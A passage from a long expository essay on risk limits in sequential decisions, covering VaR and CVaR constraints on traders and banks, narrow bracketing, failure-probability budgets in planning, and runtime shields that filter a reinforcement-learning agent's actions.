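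Pirvu and Žitković (2007), in *Maximizing the Growth Rate under Risk Constraints*, describe how this limit works. At every moment, the supervisor calculates the VaR over a coming window, assuming the trader will keep the same share of wealth in each asset, and the trader must keep it within the limit. Cuoco and colleagues use the standard Black–Scholes model of share prices, in which average returns and volatility are constant.

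The results differ mainly because the supervisor assumes fixed shares. In Basak and Shapiro's model, the trader can trade so that results are modest nearly always and disastrous with probability α. This is impossible under the supervisor's assumption, because the loss over the window depends only on how much stock the trader holds now. The VaR limit therefore becomes a cap on that holding. Pirvu and Žitković show that a trader who wants the fastest long-run growth should respond by scaling down the whole portfolio, keeping the proportions between the stocks the same.

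Repeating the test is not enough by itself. Basak and Shapiro report that the best strategy keeps its structure when they apply their own limit repeatedly. However, *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, a thesis on the same model, finds that adding one limit at an intermediate date makes traders less inclined to take excessive risks in extreme outcomes.

The table applies each rule to the same trader, using the values from Basak and Shapiro's plots: one year, a 5% interest rate, stocks that earn an extra return of 0.4 times their volatility, and a trader whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth. Both VaR limits allow a 1% chance of losing more than 10% over a year. The last column shows what Basak and Shapiro call portfolio insurance, a rule that the trader must never end the year more than 10% down.

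| Over one year | No limit | VaR limit on final wealth | VaR limit at every moment | Never more than 10% down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing more than 10% | 28% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | 60% | 65% | 12% | 10% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | 50% | 21% | 8% | 10% |
| Average gain over all years | 23% | 17% | 8.5% | 16% |

The single VaR limit makes the worst 1% of years slightly worse but the worst 5% much better. The continuous limit removes the disasters by cutting the trader's stock holding to a fifth, but it gives up half of the average gain that the single limit allows. Portfolio insurance is also a single limit on final wealth, and it prevents disasters at a much lower cost. So the problem in Basak and Shapiro's example comes from using VaR, not from setting one limit for the whole year. However, portfolio insurance requires selling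 steadily as prices fall, which a sudden drop would prevent.

The length of the window matters too. Suppose the supervisor allows a 1% chance of losing more than 10% over the next ten trading days, instead of over the next year. The trader can then hold 59% as much stock as with no limit, and has a 17% chance of ending the year more than 10% down despite passing every ten-day test.

### Traders who do not fear extreme losses

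These traders all dislike large losses, but *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies one who hardly cares how large a loss is, because successful traders collect bonuses and failed ones just leave. Armstrong and Brigo had shown earlier that a single VaR or CVaR limit on final wealth does not restrain such a trader. The trader can take a bet that usually brings a small gain but has a tiny probability of an enormous loss, and can make that probability small enough to satisfy any limit.

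A continuous limit can restrain this trader, again by capping the holding. If we ignore interest, the largest holding that passes a VaR test is

R / (zσ√Δ − mΔ),

where R is the permitted loss, Δ is the window in years, σ is the stock's volatility, m is its average return above interest, and z is 2.33 for a 1% test. With a permitted loss of $1 million over ten trading days, a volatility of 20% and an extra return of 8%, the cap is about $11 million. If the stock's return were high enough relative to its volatility, the bottom of the fraction would be zero or negative and there would be no cap. For a ten-day window, m/σ would have to be at least 11.6, far above the 0.4 in this example.

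The protection fails if the trader can also buy and sell derivatives, contracts whose payoff depends on a share price. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the trader can hold a contract that will probably make a small gain but has a small chance of a huge loss, and keep replacing it with a new one. The position passes a CVaR test at every moment, and the trader's expected satisfaction can be as high as it would be with no limit. A continuous check therefore works only when the trader cannot take a single position with a small chance of a huge loss.

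### The bank capital rule

The best-known stepwise risk rule sets how much capital a bank must hold against losses. From January 1998, regulators let large banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed for market risk. A bank had to hold at least three times its average ten-day 1% VaR over the previous sixty trading days.

The multiplier of three gives some protection over longer periods. If daily changes in value are independent and normal with a mean of zero, VaR grows with the square root of time, so three times the ten-day VaR equals the VaR for ninety trading days, or a little over four months. This equivalence is not exact if the tails are heavier or the portfolio changes in response to losses.

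The rule also gave banks a reason to misreport. Regulators raised the multiplier when losses exceeded the reported VaR too often, but only to a maximum of four. A bank that reported half its true VaR could therefore have held less capital than accurate reporting required, even at the highest multiplier, unless the regulator rejected its model. Seixas and Barbosa (2019), in *Optimal Value-at-Risk Disclosure*, treat reporting as a sequential decision problem and argue that reporting an accurate VaR may not be best for the bank.

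A rule that is sensible for one bank can change the market when many banks follow it. Basak and Shapiro calculate that traders subject to a VaR limit make share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that such traders usually reduce volatility.

The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, agreed on a new standard in 2016 and revised it in 2019. For banks that use their own models, it replaces the 1% VaR with a 2.5% CVaR, based on a period of market stress. The window ranges from 10 to 120 days, depending on how long the bank would need to exit each kind of position. For normally distributed losses, switching from VaR to CVaR makes almost no difference, since the 1% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 2.5% CVaR is 2.34. For losses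 with heavier tails, the CVaR is usually higher. But the new test still covers at most 120 days, so it does not limit a bank's losses over a year.

### A hedging experiment with nested risk

Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained neural networks to protect the seller of an option. The option paid the amount by which a weighted average of four American bank stocks exceeded $100 after one year. Each trading day, the agent chose how many shares of each bank to hold, with a 0.1% cost on every trade. Zhang and Godin simulated the share prices with a model fitted to ten years of data. Some agents minimised the static CVaR of the final loss, and others minimised the nested CVaR over 252 daily steps. At each risk level, six nested agents used different formulas to learn the risk.

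The table gives results in dollars for the 5% level, on 10,000 new price paths. The option sold for about $12.

| Result | Static agent | Six nested agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.22 | about −1.1 |
| Standard deviation of profit | 2.64 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Static 5% CVaR, one-year option | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| Static 5% CVaR, six months | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| Static 5% CVaR, two months | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

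Over the full year, the nested agents' results were more predictable but worse, even in the tail. They held fewer shares, so they earned less of the average return on stocks. The static agent used that return as a cushion against losses at the end. Two months is too short to build up much of a cushion, so the nested agents did better on the shorter tests.

Zhang and Godin take the shorter tests as a reason to prefer time-consistent objectives, but the comparison is not quite fair to the static agent. Because of CVaR's translation property, they don't let the agent observe its cash account. This is harmless for nested CVaR, but a planner for static CVaR needs to know its running loss, as the threshold method in the previous section showed. Training was also unreliable at the 1% level, where four of the six nested agents had a lower static 1% CVaR than the agent trained to minimise it.

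The nested values are a poor guide to likely losses. The static agent's static 5% CVaR was about $16 before subtracting the price received for the option. The nested agents estimated their own nested CVaR at $108 to $138. When Zhang and Godin recalculated two of these estimates by a different method, they got $150 and $154.

### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Extreme stepwise caution can also mean turning down bets that are excellent as a group. In his 1963 essay *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets.

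The hundred bets win $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing any money is about 1 in 2,300. Yet Samuelson argued that his colleague was being inconsistent. If the colleague would refuse a single bet whatever his wealth, then after 99 bets he would rather not make the last one, however the first 99 turned out. So he should prefer 99 bets to 100, and by the same reasoning 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

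The argument assumes that the colleague maximises the expected value of some function of his final wealth. It also assumes that he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, from nearly $10,000 below his present wealth to nearly $20,000 above it.

The second assumption is very strong. Someone who values wealth by its logarithm would refuse the bet only if they had less than $200. An agent with the exponential risk measure refuses it at every level of wealth if λ is above about 0.0048 per dollar. That agent also refuses the hundred bets, but it would refuse a coin toss that loses $145 or wins a billion too. Samuelson's proof is correct, but it seems more natural to doubt that anyone should refuse the single bet at all those levels of wealth than to conclude that the hundred bets are bad.

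Without the first assumption, the colleague's answer is reasonable, at least at the start. The 5% CVaR of one bet is a loss of $100, but for the hundred bets together, the worst 5% of results average a gain of about $1,900. A person who limits the static CVaR of the total can therefore refuse one bet and accept a hundred. They have to commit to all hundred in advance, though, because applying the same limit again before the last bet would rule it out. The nested CVaR of the hundred bets is a loss of $10,000, as if every toss were certain to lose.

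Samuelson's warning still applies to the size of the possible loss. The law of large numbers makes the average result per bet more predictable, but the standard deviation of the total rises from $150 for one bet to $1,500 for a hundred. Pirvu and Žitković quote a later paper in which Samuelson wrote that "with N large, you can lose real big".

### Two sensible choices that make a bad pair

Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker study a clearer mistake in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009). "Narrow bracketing" means judging each choice separately, without considering the others. Their main example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people in 1981 to make two choices at once:

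- A sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- A sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people take the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair is $10 better at the same odds, with a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

Both choices involve the same gamble, a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, a person can think of $1,000 as already lost and choose between a 25% chance of getting it all back and getting $250 back for certain. People who choose the popular pair accept $240 instead of the gamble in the first choice but turn down $250 in the second, as if they had sold the gamble for $240 and bought it back for $250.

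Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that anyone who brackets narrowly will, in some pair of simple, independent choices, pick a combination with worse odds than another available one, unless their attitude to risk has the exponential form. Among people who maximise expected utility, only those with the exponential form put the same price on a gamble whatever sure amount comes with it. A difference between two of these prices is enough to construct such a pair of choices.

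In Tversky and Kahneman's original survey, 73% of 150 people chose the worse pair and 3% chose the better one. When another 86 people saw the combined results, all of them chose the better pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the two choices in a laboratory with real money, and 28% of participants chose the worse pair. The proportion was higher in a representative survey with large imaginary stakes. Rabin and Weizsäcker also used a statistical model of the answers to estimate that 89% of people bracket narrowly. Unlike the 28%, which is a direct count, that estimate depends on the model.

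### The same mistakes in an artificial agent

The popular pair reflects a human habit of avoiding risk when choosing between gains and taking risks to avoid losses. An artificial agent need not have this habit, but it can still choose a bad pair if it judges each step separately. Suppose the hospital robot compares options by their 5% CVaR and makes a trip in two stages. In the first, it can ride the old lift, with a CVaR of 46 minutes, or use a corridor that always takes 45. In the second, it can walk for 39 minutes and ride one old lift, with a CVaR of 85, or ride two old lifts without walking, with a CVaR of 84.

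The robot takes the corridor and then the two lifts, so its trip takes 45 minutes plus two lift delays. The opposite choice at both stages would have taken 39 minutes plus two lift delays, which is six minutes shorter with the same risk. The robot makes this mistake because a second lift adds 46 minutes to the CVaR when the robot considers it alone, but only 38 when the calculation already includes another lift.

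With the exponential measure, an independent lift adds the same amount in both stages, so the robot avoids this mistake. This only works if the lift is independent. Suppose someone offers an agent two of Samuelson's bets on a single toss, one that wins on heads and one that wins on tails. An exponential agent with λ = 0.005 refuses each bet when it judges them separately, and so turns down a guaranteed gain of $100. An agent's steps are often related in this way, for example when one action is a backup for another.

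Basak and Shapiro's result also holds outside financial markets, wherever protection is limited and a rule counts failures regardless of their size. Suppose 6% of the robot's trips have a 70-minute delay and another 2% have a 400-minute delay. The hospital has one technician, who can cut the common delay to 50 minutes or the rare one to 100. Cutting the rare delay saves five times as much time on average. But if the hospital allows at most 5% of trips to be delayed by more than an hour, the technician has to work on the common delay, and the 400-minute delays remain.

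The continuous limit is harder to apply to software agents. It works for a trader in ordinary shares because halving the holding halves the possible loss, and because the supervisor can estimate the risk from the holding alone. Many of a software agent's actions, such as deleting a database, cannot be done at half size. If their rare consequences are also hard to estimate, the agent's supervisor has much the same problem as the supervisor of a derivatives trader.

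## Limits on the chance of failure, from single actions to whole trajectories

A supervisor who cannot scale down an agent's actions can still refuse those that are too likely to go wrong. The simplest rule of this kind limits the chance of failure, where a failure is any event the supervisor wants to prevent, such as a collision or a deleted database. The supervisor doesn't need to measure how bad each failure would be, because the rule treats all failures as equally bad.

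### How small chances add up

Suppose that after every possible history, the next action fails with a chance of at most ε. The agent then survives the first step with a chance of at least 1 − ε. Whatever happened there, it survives the second with a chance of at least 1 − ε, so it survives both with a chance of at least (1 − ε)². Continuing to step T gives

chance that the trajectory fails ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε.

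The first bound is exact if every step has a chance of failure of exactly ε. The second is an instance of the union bound, or Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances.

| Steps | Highest chance of failure at 0.1% per step | Per-step limit that keeps the trajectory at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 1 in 10,000 |
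| 1,000 | 63% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

To be 95% confident that an action fails at most once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure. Testing complete runs takes about as many steps, because a 1% limit per run requires about 300 runs without a failure, or about 300,000 steps if each run has 1,000.

### Conditional and average limits

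The first bound requires the limit to hold after every history. A supervisor who knows only the average failure rate at each step can conclude much less about whole runs. Suppose a fleet's logs show that at each of the 1,000 steps, 0.1% of runs have a collision, and that runs continue after a collision. If the same few faulty robots collide at every step, only 0.1% of runs have a collision. If collisions at different steps are independent, 63% of runs have at least one. If each step's collisions fall on a different 0.1% of runs, every run has one.

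The union bound covers all three cases, but here it gives an uninformative limit of 100%. A conditional limit of 0.1% rules out the case where every run has a collision, because in that case a robot that had gone 999 steps without colliding would be certain to collide at the last step.

A supervisor who adds up each action's average chance of failure can greatly overstate the chance that a run contains any failure when failures cluster in the same runs. If every action has exactly a 0.1% chance of failure, whatever happened before it, failures don't cluster, and a run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

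An average also depends on the policy that produced it. Suppose 1% of the junctions a robot passes carry a 10% chance of a collision and the rest carry none, so the average is 0.1%. If the dangerous junctions are shortcuts, a robot that learns to save time will use them more often, and the average will rise above 0.1%.

A planner can also meet a limit on average while breaking it in particular cases. In a simulated navigation task from *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), a planner could cross a zone where contact was likely or go around it. The planner applied a penalty for risk and kept adjusting its size. The mean contact rate was 26.8% under a 30% limit and 1.1% under a 2% limit. At intermediate limits, the mean stayed within the limit, but individual instances could exceed it because the penalty kept oscillating around the right value.

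### Dividing a risk budget

A supervisor can divide a trajectory's limit on the chance of failure into shares, one per step, and hold each step to its share. By the union bound, the trajectory stays within its limit as long as the shares add up to no more than that limit. Equal shares are often wasteful, though they are the obvious choice.

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, give the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves a lot of time at a corner but almost none on a straight, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin at the corner and wide margins elsewhere. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares dividing risk in this way to dividing any other limited resource among competing uses.

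Suppose a vehicle has a 5% limit on its chance of failure over 20 steps, and its position at each step has a normally distributed error. Dividing the limit equally allows each step 0.25%, which requires a margin of 2.81 standard deviations. Raising one critical step's share to 2% cuts its margin to 2.05. This leaves 0.16% for each of the other 19 steps, but their margins only grow to 2.95.

Ono and Williams's algorithm starts by giving each step an equal share of the allowed chance of failure, then plans the best path that keeps to the resulting margins. A step where the path doesn't touch the margin isn't using its full share, so the algorithm takes some of that share away. It divides the total it has taken equally among the steps where the path does touch the margin, then plans again. No round makes the plan worse, but the final plan may not be the best possible.

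Ono and Williams tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to follow the sea floor as closely as possible for 20 steps, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. An older method that spread the risk evenly kept the vehicle 99 metres above the floor on average, with an actual crash probability below 0.001%. With unequal shares, the average height fell to 55 metres and the crash probability rose to 3.7%. A third method, which planned directly on 20 random samples, reduced the average height to 51 metres, but its crash probability of 8.5% exceeded the limit. It also took 481 seconds to plan 100 seconds of travel, compared with 4 seconds for unequal shares.

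Even with well-chosen shares, the vehicle's chance of failure was only 3.7%, when 5% was allowed. The union bound counts a trajectory twice if it breaks the limit at two steps, and a vehicle that is too deep at one step is likely to be too deep at the next. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a survey, notes that the bound can be quite conservative when constraints are correlated or the shares are badly chosen. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), which plans power flows in electricity grids, notes that even the best possible shares don't remove the conservatism caused by correlation. Control engineers still use the method. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), for instance, applies the same bound and adjusts the shares during operation.

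Some tasks have no fixed end, so the limit can't be divided by the number of steps. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) lets the limit grow with time, as ρ₀ + δT, where ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and δ is the extra allowance per step. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of a collision per million steps would set ρ₀ to zero and δ to 1 in 100 million. Alternatively, if the first step gets half of a fixed limit, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the shares never add up to more than the limit, however long the run.

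### Spending the budget during the run

The supervisor can also set the shares during the run. Before each action, the supervisor estimates the action's chance of failure given everything that has happened so far and adds this to a running total. If the total would exceed the budget, the supervisor blocks the action. The chance that the trajectory fails equals the expected value of this running total, so that chance can't exceed the budget either. The agent can take more risk at steps where it gains more, without planning this in advance.

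But an agent that has used up its allowed chance of failure must be able to stop safely, which a robot halfway across a road can't do. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) similarly notes that a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can respect the limit over those steps and still reach a state with no acceptable way to continue.

*RECREG* (2026) keeps a backup policy. At step t, the system lets a learned policy act only if the backup policy could take over afterwards and keep the chance of ever failing below a threshold εₜ. The proof uses the union bound to add up these thresholds, so their sum must stay within the total chance of failure allowed for the whole trajectory. If the threshold were 1% at every step, the bound would reach 100% after a hundred steps.

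A planner that knows the probabilities can do better by giving different budgets to different outcomes. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, make the remaining budget part of the state. At each step the planner chooses an action and a new budget for every state that may follow. For a limit on the chance of failure, the rule is

chance of failing now + average of the budgets for the next states ≤ present budget,

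where the average weights each state by its probability. Chow and Pavone prove that the planner can then work backward from the last step as usual, and that the same method works if a nested measure such as nested CVaR takes the place of the average. Choosing a whole set of budgets at every step can be a large and difficult optimisation problem, though.

Suppose a robot's overall chance of failure is limited to 1%, and it is about to learn whether a ramp is icy, as it is on 10% of days. The planner can allow a 10% chance of failure on icy days and none on dry ones, since 0.1 × 10% = 1%. Because both kinds of day count toward the same limit, a risk worth taking on icy days has to compete with risks on dry days.

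This competition makes large problems hard. Ayton and Williams point out that a better action on one branch may allow more risk on an unrelated branch, so a planner can't judge either branch alone. Their planner applies a test to each history separately, and if every history passes, the complete policy is within its limit. The test rejects some acceptable policies, so on problems small enough to check, the planner's policies were on average a few percent worse than the best ones. But it took only three minutes to find a policy for a task with more than 10¹³ states.

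### Limits on expected total cost, and Haviv's objection

If failure ends the run, limiting the chance of failure is the same as limiting an expected cost. As Ayton and Williams explain, the designer assigns a cost of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 to everything else, so the expected total cost equals the chance of failure. A Markov decision process with a limit on an expected total cost is called a constrained Markov decision process.

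The expected total cost equals the sum of the steps' expected costs, whether or not the steps are correlated. If every step's expected cost is at most c after every history, the expected total over T steps is at most Tc. But when costs can be larger than 1, the expected total doesn't determine how often something goes wrong. An expected 0.01 collisions per run could mean a 1% chance of one collision or a 0.01% chance of a hundred.

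Planners can also meet such limits by mixing policies. In the navigation task above, switching between riskier and safer routes gave an expected cost of 25.5, compared with 29.3 for the best single fixed policy within the limit. The average contact rate was acceptable, but the risk on each trip depended on which route the planner used.

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, raised a more basic objection with an example that Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) go through in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. In the example, a process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, averaged over all possible outcomes. With probability one half, the process enters a regime that the agent cannot influence, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise the agent chooses between earning $10 a step and earning $20 a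 step. The $20 option means spending 10% of the time in bad states.

An agent that plans from the start has to take the $10 option, because the $20 option would bring its average chance of failure to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit. An agent that started at the choice could take the $20 option, since 10% is within the limit. The first agent gives up half its income to compensate for the risk of a regime that it has already escaped.

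A limit on an average can also permit very bad behaviour in rare states. Chong and colleagues describe a person who wants to keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%, and who can keep it at 20% without winning the lottery. With a 1% chance of winning, a winner who squandered everything and was always broke would raise the overall average only to 20.8%, which is still within the limit. The optimal plan therefore includes squandering the money if that is more enjoyable.

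The same can happen with a limit on the chance of failure. If a robot may fail on at most 1% of trips and a corridor is flooded on 0.5% of them, the planner can let the robot take a shortcut there on those trips, even though it is certain to destroy the robot.

Chong and colleagues first reply that the optimal policy is still optimal later, but for a different limit. In Haviv's example, the agent has already used part of its allowed chance of failure on the regime it might have entered, which leaves a limit of 5% when it makes the choice. They concede that this would probably not satisfy Haviv, since the limit still depends on events that can no longer happen.

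Haviv proposed applying the limit to every trajectory instead of to the average. This stops the lottery winner, but no policy can meet the limit in Haviv's own example, because half of all trajectories spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions affect. The agent may then take the $20 option, but the overall average rises to 15%, which is too high for someone who needs it to stay below 12.5%.

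Applying the limit on failures to every trajectory would allow no failures at all. A more practical protection is to add a second, looser limit that applies after every history. A hospital could limit the robot's chance of failure to 1% over all trips and 10% from any state it reaches. The robot could then no longer take the fatal shortcut in the flooded corridor, provided it had another way to continue that kept the chance of failure within 10%.

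### Filters that limit each action's relative risk

A planner can divide a budget between branches because it chooses the whole policy. This is harder for a shield, a runtime filter that either allows or replaces each action an agent proposes, because it has no information about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a filter can guarantee.

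Classical shields allow no avoidable risk. For tasks where that is too strict, Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed a shield in 2020 that limits each action's relative increase in risk. For every state, the designer calculates the chance of failure if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield blocks any action that would multiply that chance by more than a set factor.

Heck and colleagues use a three-step task to show that this does not guarantee an overall limit. At each of the first two steps, the agent can take a safe route or a shortcut that fails 10% of the time. The last step always fails 10% of the time. At every step, the lowest achievable chance of failing the task is therefore 10%. Taking one shortcut raises the chance of failure to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is 1.9 times the minimum.

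If the shield allows increases up to a factor of two, it allows the first shortcut. Once the agent has survived it, the lowest achievable chance of failure is 10% again, so the shield allows the second as well. An agent that takes both has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance of failing, which exceeds a limit of 20%. With twenty shortcuts in a row, the shield would still allow each one, and the chance of failure would be 89%.

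Even a single action can exceed the limit. If the limit is 1% and the safest action already has a 1% chance of failure, the shield also allows an action with a 1.4% chance. Heck and colleagues prove that such tasks exist for every factor and every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The shield can also be far too strict. When the lowest achievable chance is zero, any risk is an infinite relative increase, so the shield blocks every risky action, including those well within the limit.

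### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would keep the chance of failure within the limit whatever policy the agent follows, and would never interfere with a policy that already meets the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task with only five states where no shield does both.

For the proof, suppose the limit is 50%, and a fair coin flip sends the robot to the east wing or the west wing of a hospital. In each wing it can take a safe route, which always succeeds, or a risky route, which always fails. The five states are the start, the two wings, success and failure.

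A robot that takes the risky route in only one wing, east or west, fails half the time, so it meets the limit. One that takes it in both wings always fails.

Suppose the robot is in the east wing and proposes the risky route. If the shield blocks this action, it also blocks any robot that would have taken the safe route in the west wing and so met the limit. A shield that never interferes with such a robot must therefore allow the action. By the same argument, it must allow the risky route in the west wing, so it cannot stop a robot that takes the risky route in both wings.

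The shield can't distinguish between these robots. In the east wing, it receives the same history and proposed action whether or not the robot would have been careful in the west wing. A longer record of the run doesn't help, because the missing information is about a branch the robot never took. A supervisor who could read the robot's complete policy could calculate its overall chance of failure.

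The same argument works for other limits if the probabilities at the start are changed. For a limit of ν, let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The robot fails immediately with probability ν − x, enters each wing with probability x, and otherwise succeeds immediately. Taking the risky route in one wing brings the total chance of failure to exactly ν, and taking it in both brings it to ν + x. For a limit of 1%, these totals are 1% and 1.5%.

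A limit of zero is different. A policy then meets the limit only if it has no chance of failure on any branch, so one bad action is enough to show that the policy breaks the limit. The classical shield blocks exactly those actions after which the agent can no longer rule out failure. It guarantees the limit and never interferes with a policy that meets it. (For a limit of 100%, a shield that blocks nothing trivially has both properties.)

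### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that allows some risk has to assume something about how the agent behaves on branches the shield can't observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent is as safe as possible on all other branches, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the agent is as dangerous as possible on them.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

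incurred risk = sum over steps of (probability of the path so far) × (increase in the lowest achievable chance of failure).

It allows an action as long as this total is no more than the limit minus the lowest achievable chance of failure at the start. The pessimistic shield similarly adds up how far the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible chance of failure. It allows a risky action only if this total is at least the highest possible chance of failure at the start minus the limit.

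Heck and colleagues illustrate both with the two shortcuts and a limit of 20%. Measured from the start, the chance of failure is 10% if the agent avoids both shortcuts and 27.1% if it takes both. Suppose the agent proposes to toss a fair coin and take the first shortcut on heads.

- Under the optimistic shield, the agent may add up to 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points of risk. Taking the shortcut half the time adds 4.5 points, so the shield allows it.
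- Under the pessimistic shield, the agent must first remove 27.1 − 20 = 7.1 points. Taking the safe route half the time removes only 4.05, so the shield blocks the proposal. If the agent always took the safe route, it would remove 8.1 points, and the shield would then allow the second shortcut.

Suppose the agent in the example, having tossed its coin, always takes the second shortcut. This adds 4.05 points if it also took the first and 4.5 if it didn't. The totals are 8.55 and 9 points, both within the allowance of 10, so the optimistic shield never intervenes. Yet the agent fails 23% of the time, because the shield checks each path's share of the risk separately and never adds the shares together.

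In the hospital with two wings, the optimistic shield counts 50 percentage points for the risky route in either wing, because the robot enters each wing half the time. This exactly equals the allowance, so the robot may take the risky route in both. The running budget described earlier counts the action's full chance of failure given the history, which is 100% here, so it would block both risky routes, as would the pessimistic shield.

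Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit. On each path, the choices it has allowed are consistent with some policy that meets the limit, though possibly a different policy for each path. The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit, and it interferes only when some policy that breaks the limit would have made the same choices so far.

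### Deciding in advance which risks to allow

Between these extremes are what Heck and colleagues call saturated shields, which guarantee the limit but would lose that guarantee if they allowed one more policy. In the hospital example, one saturated shield allows the risky route in the east wing and blocks it in the west wing, and another does the reverse. A third allows the robot to take the risky route with probability up to p in the east wing and up to 1 − p in the west wing, so the overall chance of failure is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 50%.

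A saturated shield is thus a way to divide a risk budget between branches. Heck and colleagues prove that at least one saturated shield exists for every task and every limit that some policy can meet. Usually there are many, and none is best for every agent.

To find a shield that suits a particular agent, Heck and colleagues start with one that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's proposals. For each proposal, they calculate how often the worst policy would fail if the shield also allowed that proposal. If the result is within the limit, they add the proposal to the allowed choices. The order of the proposals matters, because accepting an unimportant risk early can leave no room for a useful one later. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one.

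The designer can also build the shield while the agent is operating. After each run, the shield uses the proposals from that run to update its list for the next, which delays every new permission by at least one run. Updating the shield immediately would avoid this delay, but Heck and colleagues show that it can break the guarantee.

Suppose the list is empty and the coin sends the robot to the east wing, where it proposes the risky route. The shield adds this route to the list because it still blocks the risky route in the west wing. If the coin had sent the robot west, the list would also have been empty, and the shield would have added the western route for the same reason. The robot therefore fails whichever way the coin lands, although either updated shield would have kept the chance of failure within the 50% limit if it had been in place from the start.

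Updating between runs avoids the problem because the list is fixed before the coin lands. The same problem can arise when a human supervisor grants exceptions one at a time. An exception that would be acceptable as a standing rule can break the overall limit if the supervisor would have granted a different exception on every other branch.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks: a small corridor with slippery floors, two drone deliveries and a battery-powered device that serves requests. For each task they used an agent that ignored safety, one trained to be overly cautious and one that acted at random, each with three limits, for a total of 36 combinations.

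The table shows four of the shields. In each cell, the first number is the chance of failure and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The "fixed increase" shield limits how much each action may add to the lowest achievable chance of failure. The memoryless shield is built from a log, like the offline shield, but depends only on the current state.

| Task, agent and limit | No shield | Classical | Fixed increase | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
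|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, ignores safety, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% | 4.4%, 84% |
| Small drone map, ignores safety, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% | 5.4%, 24% |
| Large drone map, ignores safety, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% | 0%, 16% |
| Small drone map, random, 20% | 96.2% | 0%, 72% | 5.2%, 84% | 0%, 72% | 0%, 72% | 2.7%, 81% |

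The fixed-increase shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often blocked either nothing or as much as the classical shield. The filter on relative increases always behaved like the classical shield, because every task had some policy with no chance of failure. The pessimistic shield was also about as strict as the classical one. The optimistic shield was sometimes far too lax. With a limit of 1%, the random agent had a 78.5% chance of failure on the large drone map.

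The online and offline shields stayed within the limit and usually allowed more than the other shields that stayed within it. But a shield that approves histories one by one learns almost nothing from a random agent's log, because such an agent rarely repeats a long history. The memoryless shield did better in that case (last row of the table) because an approval in one state applies however the agent got there.

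The shields needed only modest computing resources for these tasks. The online shield checked at least 700 actions per second, compared with more than 2,000 for the classical shield, and none of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. All of them require a complete model of the task, with the correct probability for every outcome, which is the larger obstacle.

### Asking the agent for more than an action

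The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the agent's next choice. Some recent designs require the agent to provide more information. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's choice includes a failure budget for each possible next state, much like the budgets of Chow and Pavone.

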